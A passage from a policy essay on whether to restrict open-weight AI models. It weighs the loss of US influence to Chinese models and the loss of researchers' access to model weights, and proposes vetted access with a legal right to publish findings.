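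Just Security also argues that the United States would lose influence by shutting down its own open development, because most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and would build on Chinese models instead. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models already handle about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. This is a good reason for the United States not to restrict open models alone. It is less relevant to an agreement that covers China, and a dangerous model is no safer when an American company publishes it.

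Researchers would also lose access to model weights, which some work on how models function requires. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers study the safety of a near-leading system. Developers of restricted models could let vetted researchers work with the weights on secure computers. That would preserve many experiments, but a company could refuse critics or end their access after an embarrassing result. Researchers would need a legal right to request access from someone other than the developer, and the right to publish what they found.
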